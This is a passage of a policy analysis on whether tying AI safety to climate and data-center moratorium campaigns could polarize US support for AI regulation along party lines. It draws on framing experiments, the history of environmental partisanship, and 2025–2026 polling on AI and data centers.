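In McConnell's experiment, the Green New Deal's name alone reduced Republican support for it, presumably because people could tell from the name whose policy it was. Linking AI risk to other threats could similarly reduce support for AI safety if it made one party's supporters see the cause as their opponents' project. How likely that is depends on how issues become partisan and how partisan AI already is.

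### Disagreement, polarization and sorting

Voters can disagree sharply about AI without dividing by party. Suppose that half of 100 Democrats and half of 100 Republicans favor mandatory testing of AI models. Knowing a person's party would not help predict their opinion. Then 30 Democrats who opposed testing learn that their party supports it and change their minds, while 30 Republicans who favored it come to oppose it. Overall support is still 50%, but it is now 80% among Democrats and 20% among Republicans. Partisan sorting is the process in which those 60 people changed their views, and polarization is the resulting 60-point gap between the parties.

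Sorting doesn't require anyone to change their mind about AI. The same gap would appear if those 60 people switched parties instead. A gap can also appear without sorting. If young people worry more about AI and one party has more young supporters, the parties will differ on average even if neither has taken a position.

Sorting matters for legislation because it makes breaking with the party riskier for legislators. A senator who does so on a sorted issue appears to be siding with the other party, rather than just disagreeing with some colleagues as she would on an unsorted one, and she may face a challenger in her next primary.

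### How an opinion becomes a badge

Nobody has time to study every danger, so people largely rely on the judgment of those they know and trust. This usually works well, because most communities include someone who listens to doctors or engineers. In *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) point out that Americans with very different outlooks agree about most risks, including medical X-rays and the health effects of smoking.

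A risk becomes a party issue when an opinion about it becomes a sign of group membership. One person's view of climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can strongly affect how her friends and neighbors see her. She therefore has good reason to agree with them, whatever the evidence. If everyone does this, each group ends up defending its own version of the facts.

Kahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the hepatitis B and HPV vaccines. Both protect against sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer, and health authorities recommended both for adolescents. State health agencies added the hepatitis B vaccine to the shots required for school, as they had done with earlier vaccines. Most parents first heard of it from their child's doctor, and well over 90% of children got it.

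The maker of the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer, wanted to establish its product before a competitor arrived. It sought fast approval for a girls-only vaccine and campaigned for state legislatures to require it. Parents therefore learned about the vaccine from political news, where commentators fought over teenage sex and corporate greed. Legislators in dozens of states defeated the proposals in 2007 and 2008.

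A weakness of this comparison is that the vaccines differed in other ways. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood, for example, so parents could accept that vaccine without thinking about their daughters' sex lives. An experiment can rule out such differences by keeping the disease the same and changing only the story about it.

### One virus, three stories

In April and May 2016, Kahan and colleagues ran such an experiment with 2,400 American adults. The mosquito-borne Zika virus was then spreading in Latin America, and researchers had linked it to babies born with abnormally small heads. Americans had heard of it, but their views did not yet vary meaningfully with ideology or religion.

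Each participant read one of three news stories, all with the same true facts about the virus and the same official advice on sex and pregnancy. The first story was only about public health. The second began with an environmental group's warning that global warming could spread Zika. The third began with an anti-immigration group's warning that illegal immigrants would bring the virus into the country. The researchers modeled both warnings on real ones.

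Participants then rated how much risk Zika posed to health in the United States and how concerned they were about it reaching where they lived. The researchers combined the two answers into one measure of concern. They also used 12 questions about equality and government to sort people by cultural outlook. Hierarchical individualists accept differences in status and want the government to leave people alone, while egalitarian communitarians want more equality and more collective action. The two groups hold very different views on climate change.

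The table shows the average concern of each group in standard deviations, where zero is roughly the average for all participants.

| Story | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Which group was more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health only | −0.20 | 0.25 | Egalitarian communitarians, by 0.45 |
| Global warming | −0.49 | 0.25 | Egalitarian communitarians, by 0.75 |
| Illegal immigration | 0.16 | −0.05 | Hierarchical individualists, by about 0.2 |

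Roughly speaking, if one person from each group read the health story, the egalitarian communitarian would be the more concerned of the two about 62% of the time. If they read the global warming story instead, the figure would be about 70%.

The reversal after the immigration story is the best evidence that the link mattered. People who had been less worried about Zika became more worried when the story blamed something they already opposed, although the medical facts were the same. The increase from 0.45 to 0.75 is statistically significant but less certain, because each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2.

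Egalitarian communitarians, who tend to worry about the climate, were no more concerned about Zika after reading that global warming could spread it. This may be the most discouraging result for campaigners. Linking Zika to climate change lowered concern on the other side without raising it among egalitarian communitarians, so average concern fell slightly. Linking Zika to immigration raised concern on one side by about as much as it lowered concern on the other.

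The experiment also offers evidence against a rival theory of why people follow their group. Some political scientists hold that busy voters adopt their party's view to save themselves the effort of thinking. If that were true, people who are good at weighing evidence should depend less on their party's view. Kahan and colleagues found the reverse when they tested belief in false statements, such as that Europe was having a Zika outbreak. People with above-average science comprehension were 27 percentage points more likely to believe this when fear of Zika suited their group than when it didn't. Among people with average comprehension, the difference was about 4 points. Better education about AI might therefore do little to protect the issue from partisanship.

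### How much of this applies to AI

The stories linked Zika to other issues in charged language. The global warming story added the virus to a "litany of risks" that included droughts and hurricanes, and the immigration story described a "flood of illegal immigrants" who brought crime and higher taxes. Both quoted advocacy groups with obvious political sympathies. Readers may have reacted to the link, the messenger or the tone, and the experiment can't separate these effects. A fourth story, in which a public health agency explained in neutral language that warmer weather lets mosquitoes spread, would have helped.

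The results are therefore most relevant to an AI campaign that borrows another movement's spokespeople and enemies. They give much less reason to expect a backlash if a disease expert calmly explains how an AI model could help someone make a virus.

The evidence is also weaker for parties than for cultural groups. When Kahan and colleagues repeated the analysis using party and ideology, only the immigration story clearly divided people. The global warming story did not reliably widen the gap between left and right. The researchers argue that cultural outlook is the better measure, and it fit their data much better. Party still matters here because senators answer to parties, and critics of joint campaigns worry most about the link to climate change.

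None of the stories changed support for policies against Zika, such as developing a vaccine. Support was already so high that the study could hardly have detected an effect. The researchers expect that repeated exposure would eventually divide people over policy too, but they tested only a single reading. AI may be similar, since large majorities already want more regulation. One divisive article probably won't change that, and nobody has tested the effect of reading such articles for years.

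### How environmental protection became a party issue

Environmental protection is probably the most useful precedent for AI, because it was popular in both parties before it became partisan. In 1990 the Senate passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act 89 to 10, and a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed them. By the 2010s the environment was among the most divisive issues in American politics.

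Jeffrey Heninger studied the change for the research group AI Impacts. The first article drawn from his report, *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, argues that the split was not inevitable, since environmentalism is more partisan in the United States today than in other countries or in the past, and more partisan than other American issues. Heninger concludes that particular people's choices must have caused the split.

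According to the summary *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate scientists and environmentalists allied with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Al Gore was their most important ally as he rose from congressman to vice president. Two failures then gave opponents something to rally against. In 1993 President Clinton proposed taxing the energy content of fuels, but the tax did not target greenhouse gases directly and exempted favored industries. In 1997 his administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, although the Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any treaty that exempted developing countries.

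Fossil fuel companies used the opening to ally with Republicans. Heninger writes that as late as 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubt about climate change. Meanwhile, environmental groups adopted their Democratic allies' positions on unrelated issues. Heninger finds that partisanship brought the environmental movement no additional public support. Congress passed fewer major environmental laws, and presidents of each party undid the other's policies.

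Campaigners play a smaller role in other explanations. One is that industry had the money and motive to turn Republicans against climate policy regardless of whom the scientists allied with. Heninger considers the companies' choices more blameworthy than the environmentalists', but he focuses on what a movement can control. This makes his account more useful to activists, though not necessarily more accurate.

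Another explanation is that voters followed party leaders. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analyzed decades of American news coverage of climate change and found that it featured politicians, especially Democrats, far more often than organized skeptics. Their later work suggests that Republican voters became more doubtful in reaction to what Democrats said. Heninger's account fits this, since the alliance with Gore is part of the reason Democrats were so prominent. But any politician who championed the issue might have had the same effect, whether or not environmentalists had courted him.

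The proposed remedies may also have put Republicans off. In a 2014 experiment, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay varied the solution that people read about before answering questions on climate science. When the solution relied on the free market, 55% of Republicans accepted a statement about rising temperatures, compared with 22% when it relied on government regulation. On this view, a party that dislikes taxes and regulation will be less willing to accept a problem that seems to require them. AI testing laws could meet the same resistance even if nobody links AI risk to another cause.

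Some of this sorting happened without anyone being persuaded. Republicans who cared about the environment in 1990 have since died, retired or left the party, and their replacements joined a party that already had a position on the issue.

*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* said Heninger's report had "some critical flaws" and that an academic conference should have rejected it. The report's comparison with other countries is open to question. It shows that partisanship was avoidable somewhere, but the United States also differs from most of Europe in having only two major parties and a very large oil and gas industry. Australia, which exports huge amounts of coal and has two dominant political blocs, has also had bitter partisan fights over climate policy.

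The history shows that broad support in both parties can disappear within a couple of decades. It is weaker evidence about linking because, in Heninger's account, the environmentalists' early mistake was choosing allies from one party, and they adopted other causes along with those allies.

### What American voters think of AI

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In October, 76% of 2,980 people gave that answer to a similar question from the University of Southern California (USC), according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026). A survey from the same month by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 66% wanted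 more regulation and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Other pollsters asked about people's fears and priorities. Pew Research Center, in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), asked whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, another Pew study, measured confidence in government and in AI companies. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether safety or innovation mattered more.

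The size of the gap between the parties depends heavily on the question.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Not confident that US companies will develop AI responsibly | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
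| Not confident that the US government will regulate AI effectively | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Government is doing too little to regulate AI | USC, October 2026 | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
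| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 86% | 18% | 68 |

The gaps between the parties are smallest when people describe their own fears and priorities, and mostly grow when answering involves judging a government that Republicans control. People who answer "too little" are partly criticizing that government, so the 18- and 24-point gaps probably overstate how much the parties disagree about what AI rules should contain. The 6-point difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance in surveys of this size, so it doesn't show that the gap shrank during 2026.

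The effect of which party is in power is clearest in answers about confidence in government. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Gottfried and colleagues found that by 2026, under Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats lacked that confidence. The Next Web (2026) suggested that the public had noticed Washington's failure to produce a coherent AI framework, which could explain why Democrats lost confidence but not why Republicans gained some.

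Loyalty to a president explains less of the change in attitudes to AI companies. In 2024, the parties distrusted these companies about equally, at 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats. Two years later, Republican distrust had fallen to 53% and Democratic distrust had risen to 65%. Many heads of technology companies had courted Trump in the meantime, so some people may have been judging the companies by their ties to him. This shift is still the best evidence that partisan sorting has begun, because the survey question is about AI developers and does not mention a politician.

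Concern about AI has also been shifting between the parties. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, and by 2025 the shares were equal. The share among all adults rose slightly to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In October, Navigator Research found that 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans felt more anxious than hopeful about AI. The polls used different questions, but together their results suggest that worry about AI, once more common among Republicans, is becoming more common among Democrats.

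Some of that 12-point gap comes from who belongs to each party. Women lean Democratic, and they were 11 points more likely than men to be more anxious than hopeful. But even if women's share were 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, this would account for only about one point of the gap.

Democrats and Republicans also differ in whom they trust to regulate AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from March 2025, 54% of Democrats but only 33% of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate it effectively, while 36% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to do so. An international agreement on AI might therefore divide Americans more than a domestic testing law would, even if it covered only AI.

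More Americans also see AI as a political priority. Navigator Research asks them to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%). Greater public attention makes action more likely, but it also gives politicians more to gain from telling their supporters what to think.

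### What the parties' leaders, donors and legislators are doing

Neither party has claimed AI safety as its issue. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 24% of people said that Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump had if she had won in 2024, the highest share for any of eight issues. The center cites this as a sign of low polarization. But 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap is large, though smaller than the gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

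Polls disagree about which party voters prefer on AI, which suggests that neither party owns the issue. In mid-September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a poll by The New York Times and Siena. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage". In October, few Americans thought that either party had the advantage, according to a poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

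Trump, who has taken a clearer position than most politicians, opposes slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. But in the poll described by Ortutay and Sanders, about 80% of adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

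Most Republican voters want more AI regulation, although Trump does not. One reason may be that they don't know his view. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans approved of his AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure, whereas almost none were unsure about his performance as president. Only 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation ahead of safety, and 28% thought the opposite. Many Republicans have therefore not yet received the cue that sorting requires, but a campaign that provoked Trump into attacking AI safety by name could deliver it.

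Competition with China, one of the issues linked to AI risk, may already be dividing the parties. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. The poll shows that people can take the danger seriously and still disagree about how to respond when slowing down could mean falling behind. It doesn't prove that talk of China changed anyone's mind, since people who already opposed regulation may find China a convenient reason.

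Political donors have split over regulation more than over party. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. It planned to support candidates from both parties. Two former congressmen, one Republican and one Democrat, then set up a rival group to back candidates who favor safeguards. Donors who spend on both parties slow down partisan sorting, because each party keeps some members who disagree with the rest.

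Congress has not consistently split along party lines on AI. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against overriding state AI laws put nearly every Republican at odds with a policy the White House later adopted. The House bill to halt data center construction, which had a broader agenda, drew only Democratic co-sponsors. This is consistent with the idea that adding causes narrows support to one party, but halting construction is also a much more drastic measure than keeping state laws, which may also explain the narrower support.

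### Political messages in three countries

In the studies so far, people knew or could guess which side a message came from. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested political messages about AI that carried no party label. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. Participants read either no statement or one of three statements by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and jobs. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined elements of both.

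Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the three statements. Among people who had read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

| Statement | Change in support for intervention | Change in willingness to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |
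| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

A politician who warned about AI could therefore persuade people that the government should act without making them any more willing to act themselves. Only about 3% of participants signed a petition, and about half of those chose the balanced one.

Battiston and colleagues also conclude that political messages reduced polarization, but they use the word differently. They mean that a larger share of the people willing to sign a petition chose the balanced one, rather than the optimistic or pessimistic one, after reading the optimistic or balanced statement. The gap between parties could grow at the same time. Suppose each party starts out evenly divided between the optimistic and pessimistic petitions. If all Democrats then choose the pessimistic petition and all Republicans the balanced one, fewer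 people back an extreme petition, but Democrats and Republicans no longer sign the same petition.

More relevant here, the statements tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. Warnings about job losses, for example, mostly affected people who had been optimistic about AI, and the results did not differ significantly by political ideology. In the Zika experiment, people's existing loyalties shaped how they reacted to the news. The most likely reason for the difference is that readers have no side to take when a politician has no party. If that is right, AI itself is not especially divisive, and people's reactions depend a lot on who talks about it and what else that person stands for. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and neither tested a message that linked AI to another global threat.

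The findings may also be out of date. Battiston and colleagues collected their data just before Trump's return to power and almost two years before the Hugging Face incident. They wanted to explain why parties were ignoring AI, and fewer parties ignore it now. The statements' effects on policy views had also disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

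The results were similar in all three countries, although their political systems are very different. Little other experimental evidence on the subject comes from outside the United States, and this evidence concerns jobs rather than catastrophe. A vote in the European Parliament is consistent with these results. In March 2024, Parliament approved the EU's AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, a margin that required support from the main groups on both the left and the right. Because Europe has so many parties, an issue is less likely to divide people into two camps, and a party that adopts AI safety does not automatically give one main rival a reason to oppose it.

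## Joining AI and climate concerns in the dispute over data centers

Data centers, the buildings whose computers train and run AI models, already connect AI with climate change because emissions rise when utilities burn more gas or coal to power them. They used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023. According to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report cited in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026), their share could be 11.8% in 2030. Some of this electricity runs websites and stores files, but AI accounts for much of the growth.

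A limit on new data centers would affect both emissions and the supply of computing power for AI, so the link between AI and climate is substantive here. But opponents of data centers often have other reasons. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that more than 800 groups in 49 states are working against about 1,500 planned sites, and describes their campaigns as a series of separate fights. Residents complain about electricity bills, water use, noise and how few permanent jobs the sites bring. Some worry about greenhouse gases, and some distrust AI companies or fear AI itself.

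### Local bans and national campaigns

Miklian (2026) found in *Data Center Constructions in the United States* that by October 2026, local governments in 445 US counties had adopted 603 moratoriums (temporary bans on new projects) and other restrictions, 534 of them in 2026. On November 3, voters in 39 places decided 42 ballot questions about data centers. Opponents of the projects won every one, with 60% to 88% of the vote.

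States have moved more cautiously. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) counted 47 state bills and resolutions passed by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations on data centers, and nine reduced incentives for building them. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it.

In July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium, a one-year pause on new "hyperscale" (very large) data centers. Industry supporters feared that other Democrats would follow her (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). By December, a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*). The same week, Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, backed tighter regulation, while environmental justice groups there wanted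 a moratorium (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

The environmental group Food & Water Watch began the national campaign in October 2025 by calling for a nationwide moratorium. It describes itself in *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* as the first national organization to do so. More than 230 groups signed its letter to Congress that December. More than 520 signed another in June 2026, according to its *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders was the first member of Congress to back the demand, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium bill that drew only Democratic co-sponsors in the House.

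### Electricity bills, the environment and party

Local votes look much less partisan than that bill. Miklian matched 38 of the 39 places to their 2024 presidential results and found that 29 had voted Republican. In Trenton, Ohio, for example, Donald Trump won 77% of the two-party vote in 2024, and 79.7% of voters sided with restriction in 2026. If the same people voted both times, at least 74% of Trump's supporters must have sided with restriction, even if every Kamala Harris supporter did too. But data centers had already become a local issue in these places, so the results may not reflect opinion elsewhere.

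National polls find a wider gap between the parties. In January 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether data centers were mostly good or mostly bad for several things. In July, the AP-NORC poll that Ramakrishnan and Sanders describe asked about AI's environmental impact and about clean power. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* summarizes a POLITICO poll published that month, which compared Harris and Trump voters' views on building a data center within three miles of people's homes.

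| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers are mostly bad for home energy costs | Pew Research Center | 44% | 33% | 11 |
| Data centers are mostly bad for quality of life nearby | Pew Research Center | 37% | 24% | 13 |
| Data centers are mostly bad for the environment | Pew Research Center | 50% | 31% | 19 |
| Oppose a data center within three miles | POLITICO | 53% | 33% | 20 |
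| Data centers should have to use clean energy | AP-NORC | About 80% | 56% | About 24 |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact | AP-NORC | About 67% | About 40% | About 27 |

Republicans and Democrats disagree less about how data centers affect energy bills than about how they affect the environment. Republicans were about as likely to say that data centers were bad for energy costs as for the environment, whereas Democrats more often said they were bad for the environment. Another Pew survey, summarized in techyes' *43 percent of americans blame data centers*, found that 43% of Americans considered data centers a major reason for rising power bills, with similar shares in both parties. These questions don't measure concern about carbon emissions separately, since "the environment" also covers water and land. The polls also don't show that a campaign about power bills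 would persuade more Republicans than a campaign about emissions, because nobody assigned people to hear one or the other.

People can also agree on a remedy while giving different reasons. In the AP-NORC poll, about six in ten adults supported limiting the number of new data centers, including most Democrats and most Republicans.

Even so, attitudes toward data centers had become more negative and more polarized by party over the previous six months, Long and Blaeser (2026) reported in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*. By October, half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their homes, up from 28% in January, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). Nearly half saw Republicans as the party more eager to build them, up from 38%. Democrats had run almost 80% of the 579 campaign ads that mentioned data centers in the most competitive races,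 and nearly all of those ads were negative.

Voters were therefore receiving the kind of party cue that drives partisan sorting. Some Republicans resisted it, including Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, who supported a pause on construction. But few national Republicans went as far, perhaps because Trump strongly supported building data centers.

### An experiment on AI's environmental effects

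Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how people's views of AI change when they read messages about AI and the climate. They recruited 2,142 American adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to five groups. Two groups read that AI could consume as much electricity as a whole country, for instance that putting AI into every Google search would take as much power as Ireland uses. Two other groups read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more alongside other policies. Within each pair, one group's text cited a scientist and the other's cited a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

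Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table combines the scientist and news versions, which produced similar results on almost every question.

| Rating | Average with no message | Effect of negative message | Effect of positive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the environment | 8.5 | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| AI's impact on humanity | 32.8 | −10.5 | +1.8 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | +5.4 | −4.2 |
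| Expected change in own use of AI chatbots | 25.9 | −9.3 | −0.6 |

The negative message changed beliefs far more than policy views. The 29-point drop is about half a standard deviation, while the 5-point rise in support for regulation is about a tenth of one. That rise is also less certain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, which gave P = 0.027. The more common two-sided test gives P = 0.053, or 0.10 without adjustments for differences between participants. Comparing the two messages with each other gives stronger evidence that they affect support for regulation. People who read the negative message ended up 9.7 points more supportive than people who read the positive one.

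The 10-point fall in expectations for humanity is the most interesting result for linking. People who had read only about electricity became gloomier about AI in general, though their average rating was still well above zero. This suggests that environmental criticism can affect people's wider view of AI. It doesn't show that they became more worried about losing control of AI, because the question mentioned no particular danger. They may have counted climate damage as a harm to humanity.

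Brodeur and colleagues asked only about environmental regulation. Someone who wants AI companies to use less power may have no opinion on whether governments should test models for dangerous abilities, so the experiment can't show whether climate messages help AI safety policy. The paper also gives no results by party. Both messages opened with the challenges of climate change, which could have put off some Republicans. The averages would hide a rise among Democrats and a smaller fall among Republicans. An experiment that replaced the negative message with one about household bills and reported the results by party would be more useful to campaigners.

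### Whether data center campaigners want AI safety rules

Bernard, who tracks bills for an environmental justice group, notes that dislike of AI itself motivates some local activists, but that the issue is "almost entirely absent" from state legislation on data centers. Legislators have concentrated on the facilities. Their bills would, for example, limit secret agreements between developers and officials, or make companies set aside money to clean up abandoned sites.

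The Food & Water Watch letter of December 2025 went a little further by including job losses from AI among its complaints. Its signers wanted a moratorium until regulations could protect communities, families, the environment and health. *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (Food & Water Watch, 2025) names Greenpeace, Physicians for Social Responsibility and Progressive Democrats of America among the signers, but no AI safety organization.

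The main exception is the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, whose conditions for ending the pause include broad labor protections as well as AI safety laws, as Bernard notes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, endorses this approach in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. Some writers on the left also see the local fights as a way to gain power over AI companies. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls a moratorium the only leverage for bringing AI under democratic control. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) treats opposition to data centers as a starting point for regulating and taxing AI. But it is most concerned about the "existential risk" of wealth and power concentrating in technology companies, not of an AI system escaping human control.

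AI safety advocates have been slow to join the dispute over data centers. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between communities protesting data centers and researchers studying catastrophic risk. One reason, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, is that the groups disagree about the threat. Some opponents of the industry fear extinction, while others dismiss that fear as industry hype. Many local campaigns focus on water, but some AI safety advocates think critics greatly exaggerate the problem, and the article supports their view.

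### What local bans do to AI development

If local bans slowed the most advanced AI, safety advocates would have a reason to support them whatever the campaigners' motives. The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about catastrophic AI risk but criticizes much of the case against data centers, doubts that bans have this effect. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if companies built none of the blocked sites elsewhere. Masley also says that companies train their most capable models at perhaps a dozen sites, and that he knows of no local ban that has stopped one. He thinks restrictions are more likely to make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users than to hold back the training of dangerous models.

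Miklian's findings also suggest that the restrictions have had little direct effect so far. Of the 445 counties with restrictions, 256 had no recorded project to stop. Companies had started building 16% of the projects whose county adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, compared with 47% of other projects. However, most of the restricted projects were new and had had less time to start. Adjusting for announcement date and project size reduced the difference to about 8 percentage points, and the data were compatible with no difference. Some restrictions also exempt existing plans. Birmingham, Alabama, for instance, paused applications for new large data centers but let two projects already seeking permits continue under the old rules.

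A national moratorium could have a much larger effect, because companies couldn't avoid it by moving to the next county. They could still build abroad, and Masley points out that this might put more AI development beyond the reach of US law.

### If data centers ran on clean power

Many voters seem to object to how companies build data centers, rather than to the AI inside them. Climate Power's *NEW POLLING* (2026) found that in February 2026 voters supported data centers run on clean energy by 25 points but opposed those run on fossil fuels by 16. If the same share was undecided in both cases, about one voter in five switched sides depending on the power source. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, so the result suits it, and opposition to data centers has grown considerably since. But a message test in Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* had a similar result. Building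 data centers with protections for consumers and the environment had a net rating of +44, while slowing or stopping construction had only +4.

A company could therefore satisfy many opponents by paying for new wind farms and keeping its costs off household bills. Trump has promoted a similar solution without the emphasis on clean energy. His administration arranged voluntary agreements in which technology companies promised to build power plants or otherwise supply their own electricity. In October, he urged developers to pay a "dividend" to nearby communities.

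Cleaner power would remove the reason that environmental groups and AI safety advocates have for cooperating, and it would satisfy only the environmental groups, because a data center can train a dangerous model on solar power as well as on gas. The alliance would not end completely, since noise and distrust of AI companies would remain. But AI safety groups that join a moratorium campaign would need its other members to insist on safety rules even after companies had agreed to cut emissions and pay for the grid. The conditions in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill are one attempt to guarantee this, but Congress could later vote to lift the pause on weaker conditions.

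### Welcoming the alliance, or fearing it

Supporters of the alliance want the members and organization that AI safety lacks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a community focused on existential risk sounded the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal that could turn public anger into political action. Data center campaigns already have members in nearly every state and have beaten some of the world's richest companies. Even Masley thinks the backlash could be a good opportunity to get more people to think seriously about AI.

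Others fear that AI safety will come to look like an environmental cause and lose Republicans, as environmentalism did. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* compares the movement to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth but spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. People start to treat her warning as one more political opinion. The essay urges AI safety groups to avoid every political position that their main aim doesn't require. It counts control over computing power among the positions they do need, so by its own standard they could support limits on data centers for safety reasons, as long as they stayed out of arguments about water and carbon.

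In the comments, one reader argues that AI safety advocates were wrong to keep away from the left, because closer ties would have made the advocates more suspicious of commercial motives and less willing to work for the companies racing to build AI. The essay's author replies that many on the left don't believe AI is powerful at all, so the two groups disagree about the basic problem.

Masley has the same worry about environmental criticism. He thinks people who believe that each chatbot prompt wastes huge amounts of energy often refuse to use AI or consider that it might be capable, and so never see how fast it is improving. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment lowered participants' expected chatbot use, which fits part of this argument. But they also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, which would be surprising if they had simply concluded that AI was useless.

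He also fears that politicians will get credit for being tough on AI by banning data centers and then see no need to regulate the models. New York is an early counterexample, since Hochul has approved both the RAISE Act and the moratorium. But she signed the act first, so her record can't show whether a moratorium makes it harder to pass later AI safety laws.

So far, the dispute has not visibly turned Republicans against AI regulation. Opposition to nearby data centers almost doubled during 2026, but in the University of Southern California's October survey, Republicans were no less likely to say the government was doing too little to regulate AI than they had been in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey early in the year. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, but if the dispute had already led Republicans to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, the share saying this would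 probably have fallen. Most voters may still see data centers as a local issue or a matter of electricity bills, and AI safety groups have mostly stayed out of the dispute, so the polls can't show what would happen if those groups joined it.

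## Broad coalitions and broad agendas in campaigning

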